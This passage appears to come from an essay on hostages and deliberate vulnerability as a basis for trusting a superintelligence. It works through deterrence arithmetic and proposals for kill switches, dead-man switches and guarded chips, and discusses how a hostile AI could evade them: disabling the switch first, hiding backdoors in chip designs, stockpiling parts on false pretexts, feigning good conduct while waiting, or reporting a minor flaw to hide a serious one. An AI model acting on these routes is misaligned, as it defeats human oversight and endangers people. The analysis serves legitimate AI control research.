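Raub and Keren tested predictions from a model of this kind in several experiments, and the results broadly supported it. *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993) reports related experiments on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if neither defects than if both do. According to Raub, the experimental evidence also shows that people trust and cooperate much more when the hostage would compensate them for a breach. This is slightly odd if the hostage is already large enough to deter a breach, because then there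 should be nothing to compensate. Perhaps people don't fully rely on deterrence and want protection in case it fails. But compensation is of little use if the breach leaves the victim dead or powerless.

### The holder may want to keep the hostage

A hostage that is valuable to its holder tempts the holder to keep it. In *The Hostage Problem*, the economist Friedman imagines a merchant who orders rice for delivery in a month. If the merchant pays a deposit, he has more reason to accept the rice, but the seller has more reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to somebody else. If the seller pays the deposit instead, the merchant is tempted to keep it. Friedman's old-fashioned solution is for the merchant to send his eldest son to stay with the seller. The son is precious to his father, but the seller gains nothing by keeping him.

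Williamson had the same worry about money. A dishonest producer might claim to have bought the special equipment but spend less than he said, then use a technicality to keep the buyer's bond. He might also obey the letter of the contract but provoke a breach by withholding information the buyer needed, which would be hard to prove. Williamson advises a king who loves his two daughters equally, and has to give one as a hostage, to send the ugly one, because her captor will be less inclined to keep her.

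Williamson gives this advice for cases where the hostage only has to separate reliable partners from unreliable ones. Where the worry is a later breach, he wants the holder to value the hostage too. A hostage that only its giver values is safer from seizure, but it doesn't compensate the holder for a breach. In the equipment example, if the buyer's 15 vanished when he cancelled, the producer would have to charge 40 instead of 35 to break even, and the buyer's average gain would fall from 17 to about 13.

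Kritikos and Tan (2005), in *Indenture as a Commitment Device in Self-Enforced Contracts*, tested a way around the problem. An employer tears a banknote in two and gives one half to a worker, promising the other half when the job is done. Neither half is worth anything alone, so neither person can profit by keeping one and breaking the agreement. In their experiment, players met a new partner in each of seven rounds. Cooperation was high and stable, and over time the torn note did significantly better than paying half in advance in the ordinary way. But the employer gains nothing by handing over the second half, and the fear of meeting an uncooperative partner still put some players off.

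The holder of a hostage can threaten to destroy it unless the giver makes further concessions, even if the hostage is worthless to the holder. Raub also points out that an employee who has moved house is less able to leave if the employer later drops the attractive policies it promised. A stronger party that puts something at risk therefore has to trust the weaker party to some extent, and may refuse for that reason.

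### How valuable the hostage must be

Suppose the stronger party gains G from a breach and C from keeping the agreement, and the hostage is worth L to it. Let p be the chance that it loses the hostage after a breach, and q the chance that it loses the hostage without one, for instance through an accident or a false alarm. On average, keeping the agreement is then worth C − qL and breaking it is worth G − pL. Keeping it pays if

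(p − q)L ≥ G − C

The stronger party's expected extra loss from a breach must be at least as large as its extra gain. In Raub's simplest model, the stronger party always loses the hostage if it breaches and never loses it otherwise, so p is 1 and q is 0, and L only has to exceed G − C. In other cases, the difference between p and q matters. If the stronger party is as likely to lose the hostage when it behaves well as when it doesn't, the hostage gives it no reason to behave well, however valuable the hostage is.

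As an invented example, let G be 100, C 60, p 0.8 and q 0.05. The hostage's value, L, must be at least 40 divided by 0.75, or about 53. If G rises to 1,000 and nothing else changes, L must be at least about 1,253. The temptation has grown tenfold, but the required hostage has grown more than twentyfold because the 60 that the stronger party gets from the agreement now offsets very little of the temptation. An AI whose abilities grew much faster than its benefits from dealing with humans would be in this position.

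The stronger party cannot always solve the problem by offering a larger hostage. Raub shows that when an honest party can lose its hostage by bad luck, it will limit the value of what it puts at risk. He notes that contracts for repaying training costs usually cover only part of them. In the present example, suppose the stronger party would get nothing without an agreement. It will then offer a hostage only if qL is no more than C, so L can be at most 1,200. A temptation of 1,000 requires a hostage of 1,253, which is more than the stronger party will offer.

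A hostage cannot support the agreement if G is greater than Cp/q, which is 960 here. Above that limit, a heavier penalty doesn't help, but lowering the false-alarm rate q does. If q fell from 0.05 to 0.01, the limit would rise to 4,800.

The condition compares average losses, so it treats a guaranteed loss of 8 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 80 as equally bad. A cautious party might be deterred by a smaller average loss, and a reckless one might need a larger one. L also has to be the hostage's worth to the stronger party, after allowing for its ability to replace what it lost.

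### What the chance of losing it depends on

The stronger party loses the hostage after a breach only if the retained means works, the holders notice the breach in time, and they act. The chance p is therefore the chance that the means works, times the chance that the holders notice in time when it works, times the chance that they act when they have noticed and are able to. If each of these chances is about 93 percent, p is the 0.8 used above. At 80 percent each, p falls to 0.51, and the hostage needed against a temptation of 100 rises from 53 to 87.

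One very low factor makes p low even if the others are high. Suppose the means is certain to work and the holders are certain to notice, but there is only a one in ten chance that they will act. Then p is 0.1, barely above the chance of a false alarm, and the hostage would have to be worth 800.

Friedman tells a story from the twelfth-century English civil war in which the holder of a hostage did not carry out his threat. King Stephen was besieging Newbury Castle, which a baron named John Marshal held for the other side. John offered to surrender if no help came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. He used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen returned and threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen had come to like William, and killing him would have achieved nothing by then, so he spared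 the boy.

The choice of hostage affects whether the holder will want to carry out the penalty. A producer needs no special resolve to keep a bond that he can spend, whereas a king has to bring himself to kill a child for no benefit. A set of study notes on Williamson misses this when it calls the whole theory of hostages redundant on the grounds that the holder either will or won't want to carry out the penalty when the time comes. The more valuable a hostage is to its holder, the more likely he is to act after a breach, which raises p, but also to invent one, which raises q. Friedman's alternative is for the holder to become the sort of person who carries out threats even when it no longer helps him. That might have deterred John, but such a character is hard to acquire on purpose and unpleasant to have if the threat fails.

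### If the means can stop the breach

So far the breach has succeeded and the stronger party has paid for it afterwards. If the retained means halts the breach instead, the stronger party gets G only when the means fails, which has a chance of 1 − p. A false alarm also costs it more than before, because it loses the benefits of the agreement as well as the hostage. Keeping the agreement now pays if

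(1 − q)C − qL ≥ (1 − p)G − pL

Here L is whatever the stronger party loses on top of the failed attempt, and it may be zero. With the first set of invented numbers and L at 0, keeping the agreement is worth 57 and breaking it is worth 20, so a means of halting can be enough without a hostage. If G is 1,000, however, breaking the agreement is worth 200 and keeping it is still worth 57, so the stronger party does better to break it.

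Putting something at risk as well could repair this. A hostage worth about 191 would be enough, compared with the 1,253 that punishment alone required, and the stronger party could still expect to come out ahead by accepting it. A more reliable means could also work, but with no hostage, p would have to be at least 0.943, so each of the three factors would need to be about 98 percent. If the temptation grew to 100,000, the means could fail no more than about once in 1,750 attempts.

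These figures also depend on the stronger party getting only one attempt. If failure brings no added penalty and it can try four times, with an 80 percent chance of being halted each time, it has a 59 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Even the smaller temptation of 100 is then worth 59 to it, slightly more than the 57 from keeping the agreement. Halting remains sufficient only if the first failure makes the next attempt harder or impossible.

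There is some evidence that people value a power to halt. *Restoring trustworthiness after adverse events* (Nakayachi and Watabe, 2005) describes a 1993 survey by the psychologist Paul Slovic about trust in a nuclear power plant. The only measure that did much to raise trust was a board of local citizens and environmentalists who would monitor the plant and could legally shut it down if they thought it unsafe. Nakayachi and Watabe interpret the plant's freedom to operate as a hostage, which the plant loses if it behaves badly. The arrangement is also a power to halt, because the board could close the plant before an accident.

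### Binding is different from reassuring

Both conditions describe the stronger party's decision, so p should be that party's own estimate. If it believes it would probably lose the hostage by breaking its promise, it has a reason to keep the promise, whether or not the belief is true. The weaker party cannot see this estimate, so its reassurance depends on what it believes the stronger party expects.

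With a hostage worth 60 and the earlier numbers, the expected penalty must reach 40 to bind the stronger party. If the stronger party puts p at 0.8, the penalty is 45, which is enough. But if the weaker party thinks the stronger one puts p at only 0.3, it will calculate a penalty of 15 and see no reason to trust the stronger party, even though that party is in fact bound.

A sham, such as a switch that the stronger party has secretly disconnected, has the opposite effect. The stronger party knows that p is zero, but the weaker party thinks they both expect the switch to work. The weaker party can also bluff. If it alone knows that the switch is a dummy, the stronger party is still bound for as long as it believes the switch works, but the weaker party has no protection if the stronger party breaks its promise anyway.

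Mistakes about the value of the hostage can have the same result as a sham. Friedman retells the Norse myth in which the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he can't break the fetter. Fenrir doesn't trust them, so the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth. The gods break their promise and Fenrir bites off the hand. Fenrir was able to detect the breach and punish it. His only mistake was to overestimate how much the gods valued Tyr's hand compared with keeping him bound. King Stephen made a similar mistake about John Marshal's affection for his son.

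Reassurance can also depend on things that don't affect the penalty. In Nakayachi and Watabe's first experiment, people read a real newspaper report about misconduct by a well-known maker of musical instruments. Some then read that the company had offered to accept monitoring and penalties, and others that it had agreed to the same terms after stakeholders demanded them. Only the voluntary offer made people trust the company more. Nakayachi and Watabe also mention what happened in Japan after inspectors found a cow with BSE, or mad cow disease. The government tightened its checks so much that a company shipping infected meat would probably have been ruined, but consumers kept avoiding beef for a long time.

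The two parties are also likely to know about different parts of p. A stronger party that designed or installed the means may know better than anyone whether it works and whether a breach would be visible. The holders know more about whether they would use it. Each may therefore be wrong about the factor the other knows best, and a weaker party that is determined to act may still fail to deter a breach if the stronger party expects it to hold back, as King Stephen did.

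## Whether accepting vulnerability proves goodwill

A well-chosen hostage gives the stronger party a reason to keep its word, whatever it thinks of the weaker party. But the weaker party may also want to know how the stronger one would behave if breaking its word no longer carried a penalty, and may hope to learn this from the stronger party's willingness to be vulnerable.

### Trust and reliance

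In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. We trust people when we depend on their goodwill, but we can also rely on their habits or their fear. In one example, shoppers learn that somebody has been poisoning the food at their local shop. They may have to keep buying there, and they may count on the new security guards to deter poisoners, but they no longer trust the people around them.

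Baier first tried to define trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, Baier (1997) explained that this acceptance need not be voluntary, and that the person who trusts need not have thought about betrayal at all. Deliberate vulnerability is narrower because the party accepting it must know the risk and choose it.

Baier's later lectures, *Trust* (1991), consider the person being trusted. Someone who does what others trust him to do only because he fears the consequences of being found out is not trustworthy. People who learn this have good reason to stop trusting him, though they may still rely on him. Baier describes a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and he knows that she has spies. A hostage that works purely as a deterrent puts the weaker party in the wife's position, able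 to rely on the stronger party without trusting it, which may be good enough for many purposes.

In most of Baier's cases, the person who trusts is the one at risk. A stronger party that deliberately makes itself vulnerable takes on the risk, so it could be the one doing the trusting. Taking that risk does not necessarily show goodwill. Few people would hand a weapon to somebody they planned to wrong, but the stronger party may be relying on the weaker party's fear, or on its own ability to predict what the weaker party will do, instead of on trust. According to *The Moral Weight of Trust*, Baier argued in 1992 that only those with limited knowledge and control can give trust, so an all-knowing and all-powerful God could not. A superintelligence would have limits, but the better it could predict what humans would do with an off switch, the less trust it would show by leaving the switch with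 them.

The weaker party also remains exposed, because keeping a means of harming the stronger party does not remove that party's power to harm it. Baier describes a similar relationship between parents and a young child, in which the parents have enormous power but are also vulnerable to the child, at first only slightly and then more each year. She thinks the child's best reason for confidence is that a loving parent would suffer from any harm to the child. A hostage also ensures that the stronger party would suffer if it harmed the weaker one, but it does not require love. Someone who knows only that the stronger party would suffer cannot tell whether the reason is love or a hostage.

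### What acceptance can reveal

Baier thinks the special danger of trust is disguised ill will. Signalling theorists model this danger by assuming that the stronger party is one of two types. A friendly party would keep the agreement even without a penalty for breaking it, and a hostile one would break it as soon as it benefited from doing so. Only the stronger party knows which type it is.

Suppose the weaker party initially thinks the stronger party is equally likely to be friendly or hostile. Suppose also that 90 percent of friendly parties and 10 percent of hostile ones would accept vulnerability. Out of 100 parties of each type, 90 friendly and 10 hostile ones would accept, so acceptance raises the chance that the stronger party is friendly from 50 to 90 percent. But if 80 percent of hostile parties would accept because they expect to escape the penalty later, 90 of the 170 parties that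 accept would be friendly, and the chance would rise only to about 53 percent.

The result also depends on the weaker party's initial belief. If it starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance that the powerful party is friendly, accepting vulnerability raises this to 50 percent with the first set of figures and to 11 percent with the second.

Refusal can be more informative than acceptance. In the case where most hostile parties accept, 10 friendly and 20 hostile parties refuse, so a refusal lowers the chance of friendliness from 50 to 33 percent. This is unfair to a friendly party that refuses because it fears false alarms.

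A hostile party expects to lose more than a friendly one by accepting vulnerability only if it thinks the means retained against it will still work when it commits a breach. Either party could lose its hostage by accident, but the hostile one would also expect to lose it in response to the breach. If it is confident that it can disable those means beforehand, it risks no more than a friendly party does.

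The weaker party must also estimate how many hostile parties would accept vulnerability. For companies or governments, it may have past cases to draw on. But nobody has seen how superintelligences, hostile or not, respond to such an offer, so the estimate would be largely a guess, and the gap between 90 and 53 percent depends entirely on it.

### Costs that a hostile party would also pay

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, analyse a similar problem between states. They suppose that the United States might develop AI powerful enough to threaten its rivals' survival, and that a rival might start a war to prevent this. The United States would then want to show that it would not use the AI to destroy other countries' sovereignty. Following Quek, they sort the costs it could take on to show this into four kinds.

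| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its promise | A public promise that voters would punish leaders for breaking |
| Sunk | At once | None | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Installment | Later | None | The upkeep of a foreign base |
| Reducible | At once | It recovers the cost if it keeps its promise | Assets deposited with a third party |

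Patell and Guest show that sunk costs cannot prove sincerity here. To use invented numbers, suppose a rival will attack unless it is convinced that the United States is restrained, and war would cost the United States 50. A secretly aggressive United States would also gain 100 by dominating the rival later. A restrained United States would pay up to 50 to avoid the war, while an aggressive one would pay up to 150 to avoid it and dominate the rival later. The aggressive state can therefore match any payment the restrained one would make. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

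An employee who plans to stay gives up less by buying a house near the office than one who plans to leave. In Patell and Guest's model, by contrast, the hostile type gives up the same amount as the friendly type and gains more from peace.

Tying hands works better, but it doesn't reveal the state's type either. Suppose the United States would lose at least 100 if it broke its promise. An aggressive United States would agree to this penalty to avoid the war, and would then have no reason to break the promise. A restrained one would agree to it too, so the rival is safe in both cases but learns nothing about which type it faces. Patell and Guest find the same result for reducible costs, which they consider among the more promising options because these costs don't depend on anyone's willingness to punish a liar.

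An exception is an aggressive state that would prefer an early war to keeping its promise, perhaps because it expects rivals to catch up if it holds back. Suppose it would lose 60 by holding back and 50 in a war, and the penalty for a breach is at least 150. It would then refuse to accept the penalty, revealing that it is aggressive. Similarly, a hostile AI might reveal itself if it preferred immediate shutdown to living under a restraint, but that preference seems unlikely if the AI has even a small chance of removing the restraint later.

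Patell and Guest also consider what they call foreclosure guarantees, which are actions that would make it impossible for the United States to harm its rivals in this way. Rivals confident in such a guarantee would be completely reassured, but they still wouldn't know what the United States would do if it were able to harm them.

### When power or aims change

Patell and Guest's power-shift problem is the one Fearon's rising state faces, since a promise of restraint has to hold after the balance of power has changed. A sum that seems huge today might be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Patell and Guest think the country would still have some reason to protect its reputation, since it might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough to make it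 keep its promise.

The type-shift problem is that a restrained state may become aggressive. New leaders may take office, or the existing ones may change their minds as domination becomes possible. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that could fight now will hold back only if the chance of such a change is no more than its loss from war divided by its loss from domination. If the rival would lose 50 from war and 1,000 from domination, it will tolerate a chance of up to 5 percent.

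This calculation assumes that a state that turns aggressive will then use its power. But a penalty large enough to restrain an aggressive state should also restrain one that becomes aggressive later, unless the change makes it want more than anyone had allowed for. A turn to aggression therefore weakens evidence of goodwill more than it weakens a penalty.

The argument about sunk costs applies to an AI almost unchanged. A hostile AI that expects humans to shut it down if they distrust it would gain more from their trust than a friendly one would, so it should be willing to give up at least as much for it. Years of useful work for humans could be a sunk cost of this kind, if the AI would do the work either way while it waited. The power-shift problem may be worse for an AI, because its capabilities could grow faster than a country's. An AI faces no pressure from voters, although it might care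 about its reputation with other AIs.

Type shift would take a different form in an AI. A government changes when people leave office, whereas developers can retrain or replace an AI, and the AI might eventually modify itself. Patell and Guest also worry that a system which can't or won't help a state dominate others might help build a successor that will. An AI could be more stable than a government in one respect, since its developers can store an exact copy of it. But an unchanged system may still act differently once it has new options.

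Humans also have less reason to accept risk from an early AI than a state has to accept it from a rival. The state's alternative to trust may be a terrible war, while switching off the AI would do far less harm. If switching it off did humans 1 unit of harm, including the benefits they gave up, and a hostile superintelligence would do them 1,000, they should tolerate at most a 0.1 percent chance of a breach. The tolerable chance would be higher if another developer was about to build something worse, because switching off the first AI would then prevent much less harm.

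Patell and Guest are more optimistic about cases where the rival is unsure whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the United States will get it, or whether the United States would abuse it. A modest signal might then be enough to prevent a war. A rival may also expect to catch up, in which case the promise only has to last until then. Humans could have similar doubts about an AI's power and intentions, but they could not expect to catch up with a superintelligence, so its promise would have to last much longer.

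### Good conduct under a strong deterrent

A weaker party can make up for poor evidence of goodwill with a better deterrent, because the chance of a deliberate breach is roughly the chance that the stronger party is hostile times the chance that a hostile party would not be deterred. If accepting vulnerability has raised the chance that the stronger party is friendly to 90 percent, the remaining 10 percent chance of hostility is twice the risk that the rival in the earlier example would tolerate. If a hostage would also deter at least half of hostile parties, the risk of a breach falls to 5 percent or less.

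However, a better deterrent makes later compliance weaker evidence of goodwill. Suppose a party is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a friendly party always keeps the agreement. With a weak hostage, a hostile party has a 40 percent chance of keeping the agreement for the first year. If the year passes without a breach, the chance that the party is friendly rises to about 71 percent. With a strong hostage, a hostile party has a 99 percent chance of keeping the agreement that year, so a year without a breach raises the chance that the party is friendly to barely above 50 percent.

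If each year were an independent test, ten quiet years with the weak hostage would make friendliness almost certain, while ten with the strong hostage would raise its probability only to about 53 percent. But the years would not be independent, because a hostile party waiting for a better opportunity may behave well in all of them. Even a long record under a weak hostage could therefore be misleading.

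A friendly party has reason to regret that its hostage, which makes others willing to deal with it, also prevents it from showing that it would have behaved well anyway. If the penalty later becomes too small to deter the stronger party, perhaps because that party has grown, the weaker party may not know what to expect, despite the stronger party's spotless record.

The weaker party could occasionally relax the penalty to see whether the stronger party still behaves well. This gives useful information only if the stronger party believes it could get away with a breach and the weaker party would in fact notice one. A competent hostile party might recognise the test, or wait for a chance to gain more. The weaker party also has to keep the stakes low for its own safety, so good behaviour in the test doesn't show much about how the stronger party would act with everything at stake.

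Baier's account suggests also looking at how the stronger party uses its discretion. She thinks that when we trust others, we give them some freedom to decide how to look after what we care about, and that trustworthy people can show their concern in ways nobody planned. For example, an AI might discover a flaw in its own off switch and report it before anyone else knew. The threat of a penalty for breach would not explain the report, because the AI could have kept quiet at no risk. Reporting the flaw would be better evidence of goodwill than leaving a working switch alone, though a hostile AI could report a minor flaw to distract from a serious one.

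### Would an AI keep its word?

If a penalty can't last and good conduct under it proves little, humans might hope that an AI would keep a promise simply because it values keeping promises. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, argue against this hope in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, from If Anyone Builds It. They imagine a young AI that doesn't care what people want but that people could still shut down. Humans offer to let it become a superintelligence if it promises them a large share of the universe's resources.

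The researchers expect the AI to break this promise. They think human honour is an accident of evolution. A good reputation is useful, but its benefits are distant, and a general dislike of cheating evolved more easily than a tendency to be honest only when honesty benefits them. Training an AI is a different process and is unlikely to produce the same dislike. Even people often break their word when they are much stronger than the other side, as European colonists did when they broke treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist. Humans would also be unable to punish the AI once it is a superintelligence.

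Another argument is that even if the AI could bind itself, humans could not tell whether it had. It might be lying, or sincerely mistaken about what it would want after it had grown. *Can't we make the AI promise to be friendly?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that if humans would release promise-keepers and betrayers alike, an AI with other aims gains nothing by being a promise-keeper.

The researchers compare this to buying a used car. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the price is $8,000. The buyer should therefore pay only if the chance that the car works is at least 80 percent. But a clever salesman who sees that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out a broken car. Similarly, an AI might be honest only with those able to catch it lying. The earlier example treated the proportion of hostile parties that accept vulnerability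 as fixed, but it could rise because the weaker party is easy to fool.

Asking the AI for help doesn't solve the problem. It could offer tools for reading its mind or design safeguards against itself, but *If Anyone Builds It* warns that an AI clever enough to build strong safeguards could also make them easy to bypass later. An AI's promise to leave in place whatever means humans retain against it is no easier to check.

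The MIRI researchers think that promises between powerful minds are possible. They have studied programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and the researchers proved that any two FairBots cooperate. Humans would need a similar ability to look at a young AI and work out what the resulting superintelligence would do. They would also have to refuse to release any AI that would break its word. An AI would then have an incentive to keep its word.

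*Honorable AI*, an essay by Kaarel, is more hopeful that some minds would keep a promise for its own sake. Kaarel imagines a mind that never lies and can reliably commit itself to future actions. Humans offer it freedom and half the universe if it promises to prevent dangerous AI for a thousand years and leave them the other half. Since it won't lie, it can say yes only if it intends to keep the promise. If it prefers the deal to no deal, it will make the commitment and then say yes truthfully.

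Kaarel concedes that dishonourable AIs would also promise to be generous to humans, so the promise doesn't screen them out. It does change how an honourable AI behaves, since most honourable minds would be much less generous if they hadn't promised to be. Humans therefore have to screen out dishonourable AIs earlier. They might, for example, study what an AI writes for its own kind about honesty in strange situations, before it suspects that anyone outside is looking for an honest mind.

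This screening would have to be very accurate if honourable AIs are rare. If one AI in 1,000 were honourable, and a test passed 90 percent of the honourable ones and 1 percent of the others, only about 8 percent of the AIs that passed would be honourable. To raise that share above half, the test would have to pass fewer than about one in 1,100 dishonourable AIs. Kaarel thinks that making even one honourable AI may be harder still, and that the vast majority of AIs trained to look honourable on tests would fail when it mattered. The essay doesn't claim that the plan is practical in a race between developers.

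A commenter on the essay objects, much like the MIRI researchers in their point about salesmen, that a mind may naturally be honest with those who can detect lies and dishonest with those who can't. The commenter suggests that someone who could trick baby-eating aliens with a false promise perhaps should. Kaarel replies that a mind would get more offers if it were known to keep its word even to those who can't tell whether it is honest, and that lying about its own principles would make it harder to think and plan with its peers. The commenter remains unconvinced and would keep commitments to humans out of care for them. That motive doesn't help a weaker party that the stronger one doesn't care about.

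Both sides agree that humans would have to be able to recognise an honourable AI, but they disagree about whether it would stay honourable as it became smarter. The MIRI researchers say that a weaker AI may well keep deals, but that it effectively becomes a different person as it gets smarter, and few adults feel bound by promises they made at age four. Kaarel expects that a careful mind could preserve a commitment while improving itself, and thinks it might not need to improve very much, since a top human mind running a hundred times faster could perhaps be enough.

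When asked, however, Kaarel could not name a person who had more than a 90 percent chance of making such a promise to aliens and keeping it, but thought that some investigation would turn one up. If it is this hard to be sure of a human, it would presumably be much harder to be sure of an AI. Humans who could be sure of an AI would have less need of a retained means, but they might still want one in case an honourable AI made a mistake.

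## What an advanced AI could leave in human hands

Humans who want to keep a way to stop an advanced AI, whether or not they trust it, have to find one that works against software. An AI can run in many places at once and restart from a stored copy, but it needs chips, electricity and, for now, people to maintain both.

Several existing proposals could be adapted, though their designers had other purposes. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes that humans build a kill switch into every computer. Patell and Guest designed their most ambitious commitments for the United States to offer its rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that states leave their AI projects open to sabotage by other states. In all of these, humans or governments create the vulnerability and the AI has no say. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy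 come closest to describing an AI that volunteers when they remark that a superintelligence which humans treated with respect might "accept deterrence as part of the general respect for the law". Still, a superintelligence that could remove any of these vulnerabilities but left it in place would be deliberately vulnerable.

### Five tests for a retained means

Any means that humans keep for use against the AI should reach every copy of it that could continue a breach of the agreement. It should work without the AI's help, since an AI that runs the telephone network could decline to pass on the order. It should also survive an attack by the AI, which chooses when to break the agreement and would presumably attack the means first. Using it should not harm humans so much that the AI would expect them to hold back. The AI also has to care about what it would lose.

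These tests help determine whether a hostage meets the condition for working. The chance that the AI loses the hostage after a breach, p, is lower if the switch misses some copies or if humans are afraid to use it. The value of the hostage, L, is zero if the AI doesn't care about losing it.

Stopping every copy of an AI is hard because a small chance of failure on each machine adds up across many machines. Suppose an AI runs on 1,000 machines and a switch has a 99.9 percent chance of stopping it on each, independently of the others. The chance of stopping it on all of them is about 37 percent. To raise that to 99 percent, the chance of failure on each machine could be no more than about 1 in 100,000.

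The table gives a rough judgment of five means, assuming that their builders do the job well.

| Means | Reaches every copy | Works without the AI's help | Survives a first move | Humans can afford to use it | The AI cares about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill switch in every device | Only if no device lacks one | Yes, unless the AI tampered with the design | Partly | If essential services can run without the AI | If it wants to keep running |
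| Chips on sites that humans control | No | Yes, if guards can act by hand | Doubtful | Yes, a little at a time | If it can't soon replace them |
| Need for human labour | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Until the AI has robots or large stocks | A strike would be costly | If it has long-term plans |
| Automatic destruction of assets | Only those wired to the trigger | Only if the sensors are independent | Doubtful | No decision needed, but false alarms are costly | Depends on the asset |
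| Weapons against data centres | Only at known sites | Yes, with simple enough equipment | Doubtful | At a high price | If it wants to keep running |

### A kill switch in every device

Earlier researchers asked whether an AI would let people switch it off, for instance in a model called the off-switch game. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy add that a switch might deter an AI as well as stop it. As a worst case, they assume the AI can rewrite any software on any device and steal any encryption key that ordinary software handles. An off switch inside the AI's own code would be useless against such an AI, and a switch on one machine would not stop copies on others.

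Their switch is a hardware component, separate from the main processor, that receives a kill signal by radio or over the internet. The signal can target one AI or all of them. The component clears the AI's code and data from the device and blocks their return, because an AI that only lost power could restart from files on a drive. The owner can keep using the device.

People would have to retrofit or destroy any computers and storage media too old to have the component. Every country would have to require the component by law and allow devices without it to be destroyed. The AI could survive if one country refused, or if one warehouse of old drives was forgotten.

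Related components would sit on the connection between a computer's processor and its other parts, where software on the processor cannot bypass them. They would keep their encryption keys where the processor cannot read them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy think that simple, well-placed circuit breakers like these could offset an AI's advantage in handling complex systems. That is plausible for attacks by software, but Wittkotter and Yampolskiy acknowledge that an AI that helped design the processors could leave a hidden way in. They recommend open designs that many experts keep checking, which helps only if the experts can find what a superintelligence has hidden.

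The AI might also begin by killing the people in charge of the switch. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy therefore add a dead-man switch, which shuts the AI down if a device stops receiving a regular signal that all is well. An AI that wiped out humanity would then destroy itself too. The dead-man switch is less useful against bribery or blackmail, because a corrupted operator can keep sending the signal.

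A working off switch has no deterrent effect if people are unwilling to use it. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy expect people to come to rely on services that an AI provides, and they worry that officials would be too afraid of losing those services to enforce the law. They propose requiring every public service to work without the AI. The AI may design the software for a hospital or a power grid, but the software has to keep running after the AI is gone. The drawback is that people would have to give up any service that only the AI can provide or accept that they might suddenly lose it.

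They also want countries to run "shelters" where law-abiding AIs can store backups. A shelter would give hidden AIs a reason to come forward, and it would mean that the kill signal need not destroy an AI permanently. If humans restore only the AIs that kept the agreement, a backup greatly reduces what an AI loses in a false alarm without reducing what it loses by breaching the agreement. The deterrent would be weaker if an AI expected to be restored even after a breach, since it would then lose only some time. Reducing the losses from false alarms matters because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, they can limit how large a hostage an honest party will offer. The AI would have to trust humans to distinguish a false alarm from a breach and to restore it after a false alarm.

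### Chips on sites that humans control

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could put money or other assets in escrow, held by a third party, and forfeit them if it used AI to threaten a rival's survival. But if the third party returned the assets on a fixed date, the United States could wait until it had them back before breaking its promise.

They therefore prefer an asset that its owner can use while someone else holds it. For example, the United States could place many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and run its programs on them remotely. The arrangement could last indefinitely, because the United States would still benefit from the chips. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips.

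A superintelligence could do something similar by running on computers in buildings that humans own and guard. If all its chips were there, cutting them off would halt it. If only some were, humans would hold those chips hostage, and the AI could carry on elsewhere with less computing power. Guards could cut the cables or wreck the machines by hand, without relying on a network. They could also shut down a few racks at a time to penalize a minor breach, which is a more believable threat than shutting everything down.

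A fixed escrow matters less as the stronger party grows richer, so Patell and Guest suggest that the amount could grow with the economy. An agreement with an AI should probably require it to keep a share of its chips at risk, rather than a fixed number. Suppose an AI keeps 40 percent of its chips at human sites, then doubles its total every year without adding any there. After three years, only 5 percent would be at risk. Losing those chips would also be a small penalty if the AI could replace them quickly.

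An AI strong enough to break the agreement might also be able to take its chips back. Patell and Guest's partial answer is that the host can destroy the assets as soon as it notices a breach, so the offender has to attack its victim and the escrow at the same time. This is harder than attacking the victim alone, but a superintelligence might be unusually good at coordinating attacks. It could also copy its programs elsewhere beforehand and accept the loss of the hardware.

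### Relying on people for chips and repairs

People still run the power stations, repair the data centres and operate the chip factories, so today's AI systems would eventually stop if humanity vanished. Engineers could try to prolong this dependence by designing data centres that cannot run without people. A superintelligence could prolong it by declining to build robots that would replace human workers.

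The main advantage of making an AI depend on human labor is that nobody has to decide to use this safeguard. An AI that killed everyone would automatically lose its workforce, and it couldn't prevent that by deceiving or disarming the people who control an off switch.

But equipment wears out slowly. If a tenth of an AI's working chips failed each year and it could not replace them, it would still have about 59 percent after five years. It could use those years, and the factories humans had left behind, to automate the work. Dependence on humans would therefore deter it only if automating the work took longer than its equipment would last. An AI planning a breach could give itself more time by stockpiling chips and spare parts and claiming to be preparing for shortages.

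This dependence also protects only the people whose work the AI needs. A superintelligence could spare chip engineers and electricians, force them to keep working, and do as it liked with everyone else. The risk of losing its workers would therefore do more to deter it from exterminating people than from dominating them.

People who were still free could respond to a lesser breach by striking or refusing to sell chips. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which gave the states that controlled it a way to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But a ban on sales would not affect the chips an AI already had. It would also need cooperation among companies and countries that could each profit by breaking it. If humans relied on the AI for medicine or food, a strike might hurt them before it hurt the AI.

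### Assets destroyed automatically

King Stephen could not bring himself to kill John Marshal's son, and an AI might expect humans to hesitate too. Automatic degradation, another of Patell and Guest's ideas, removes the need for anyone to decide. Their simplest example is a switch that would cut power to crucial American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. For an AI, a similar switch might erase stored data or disable a block of chips when sensors detected a breach.

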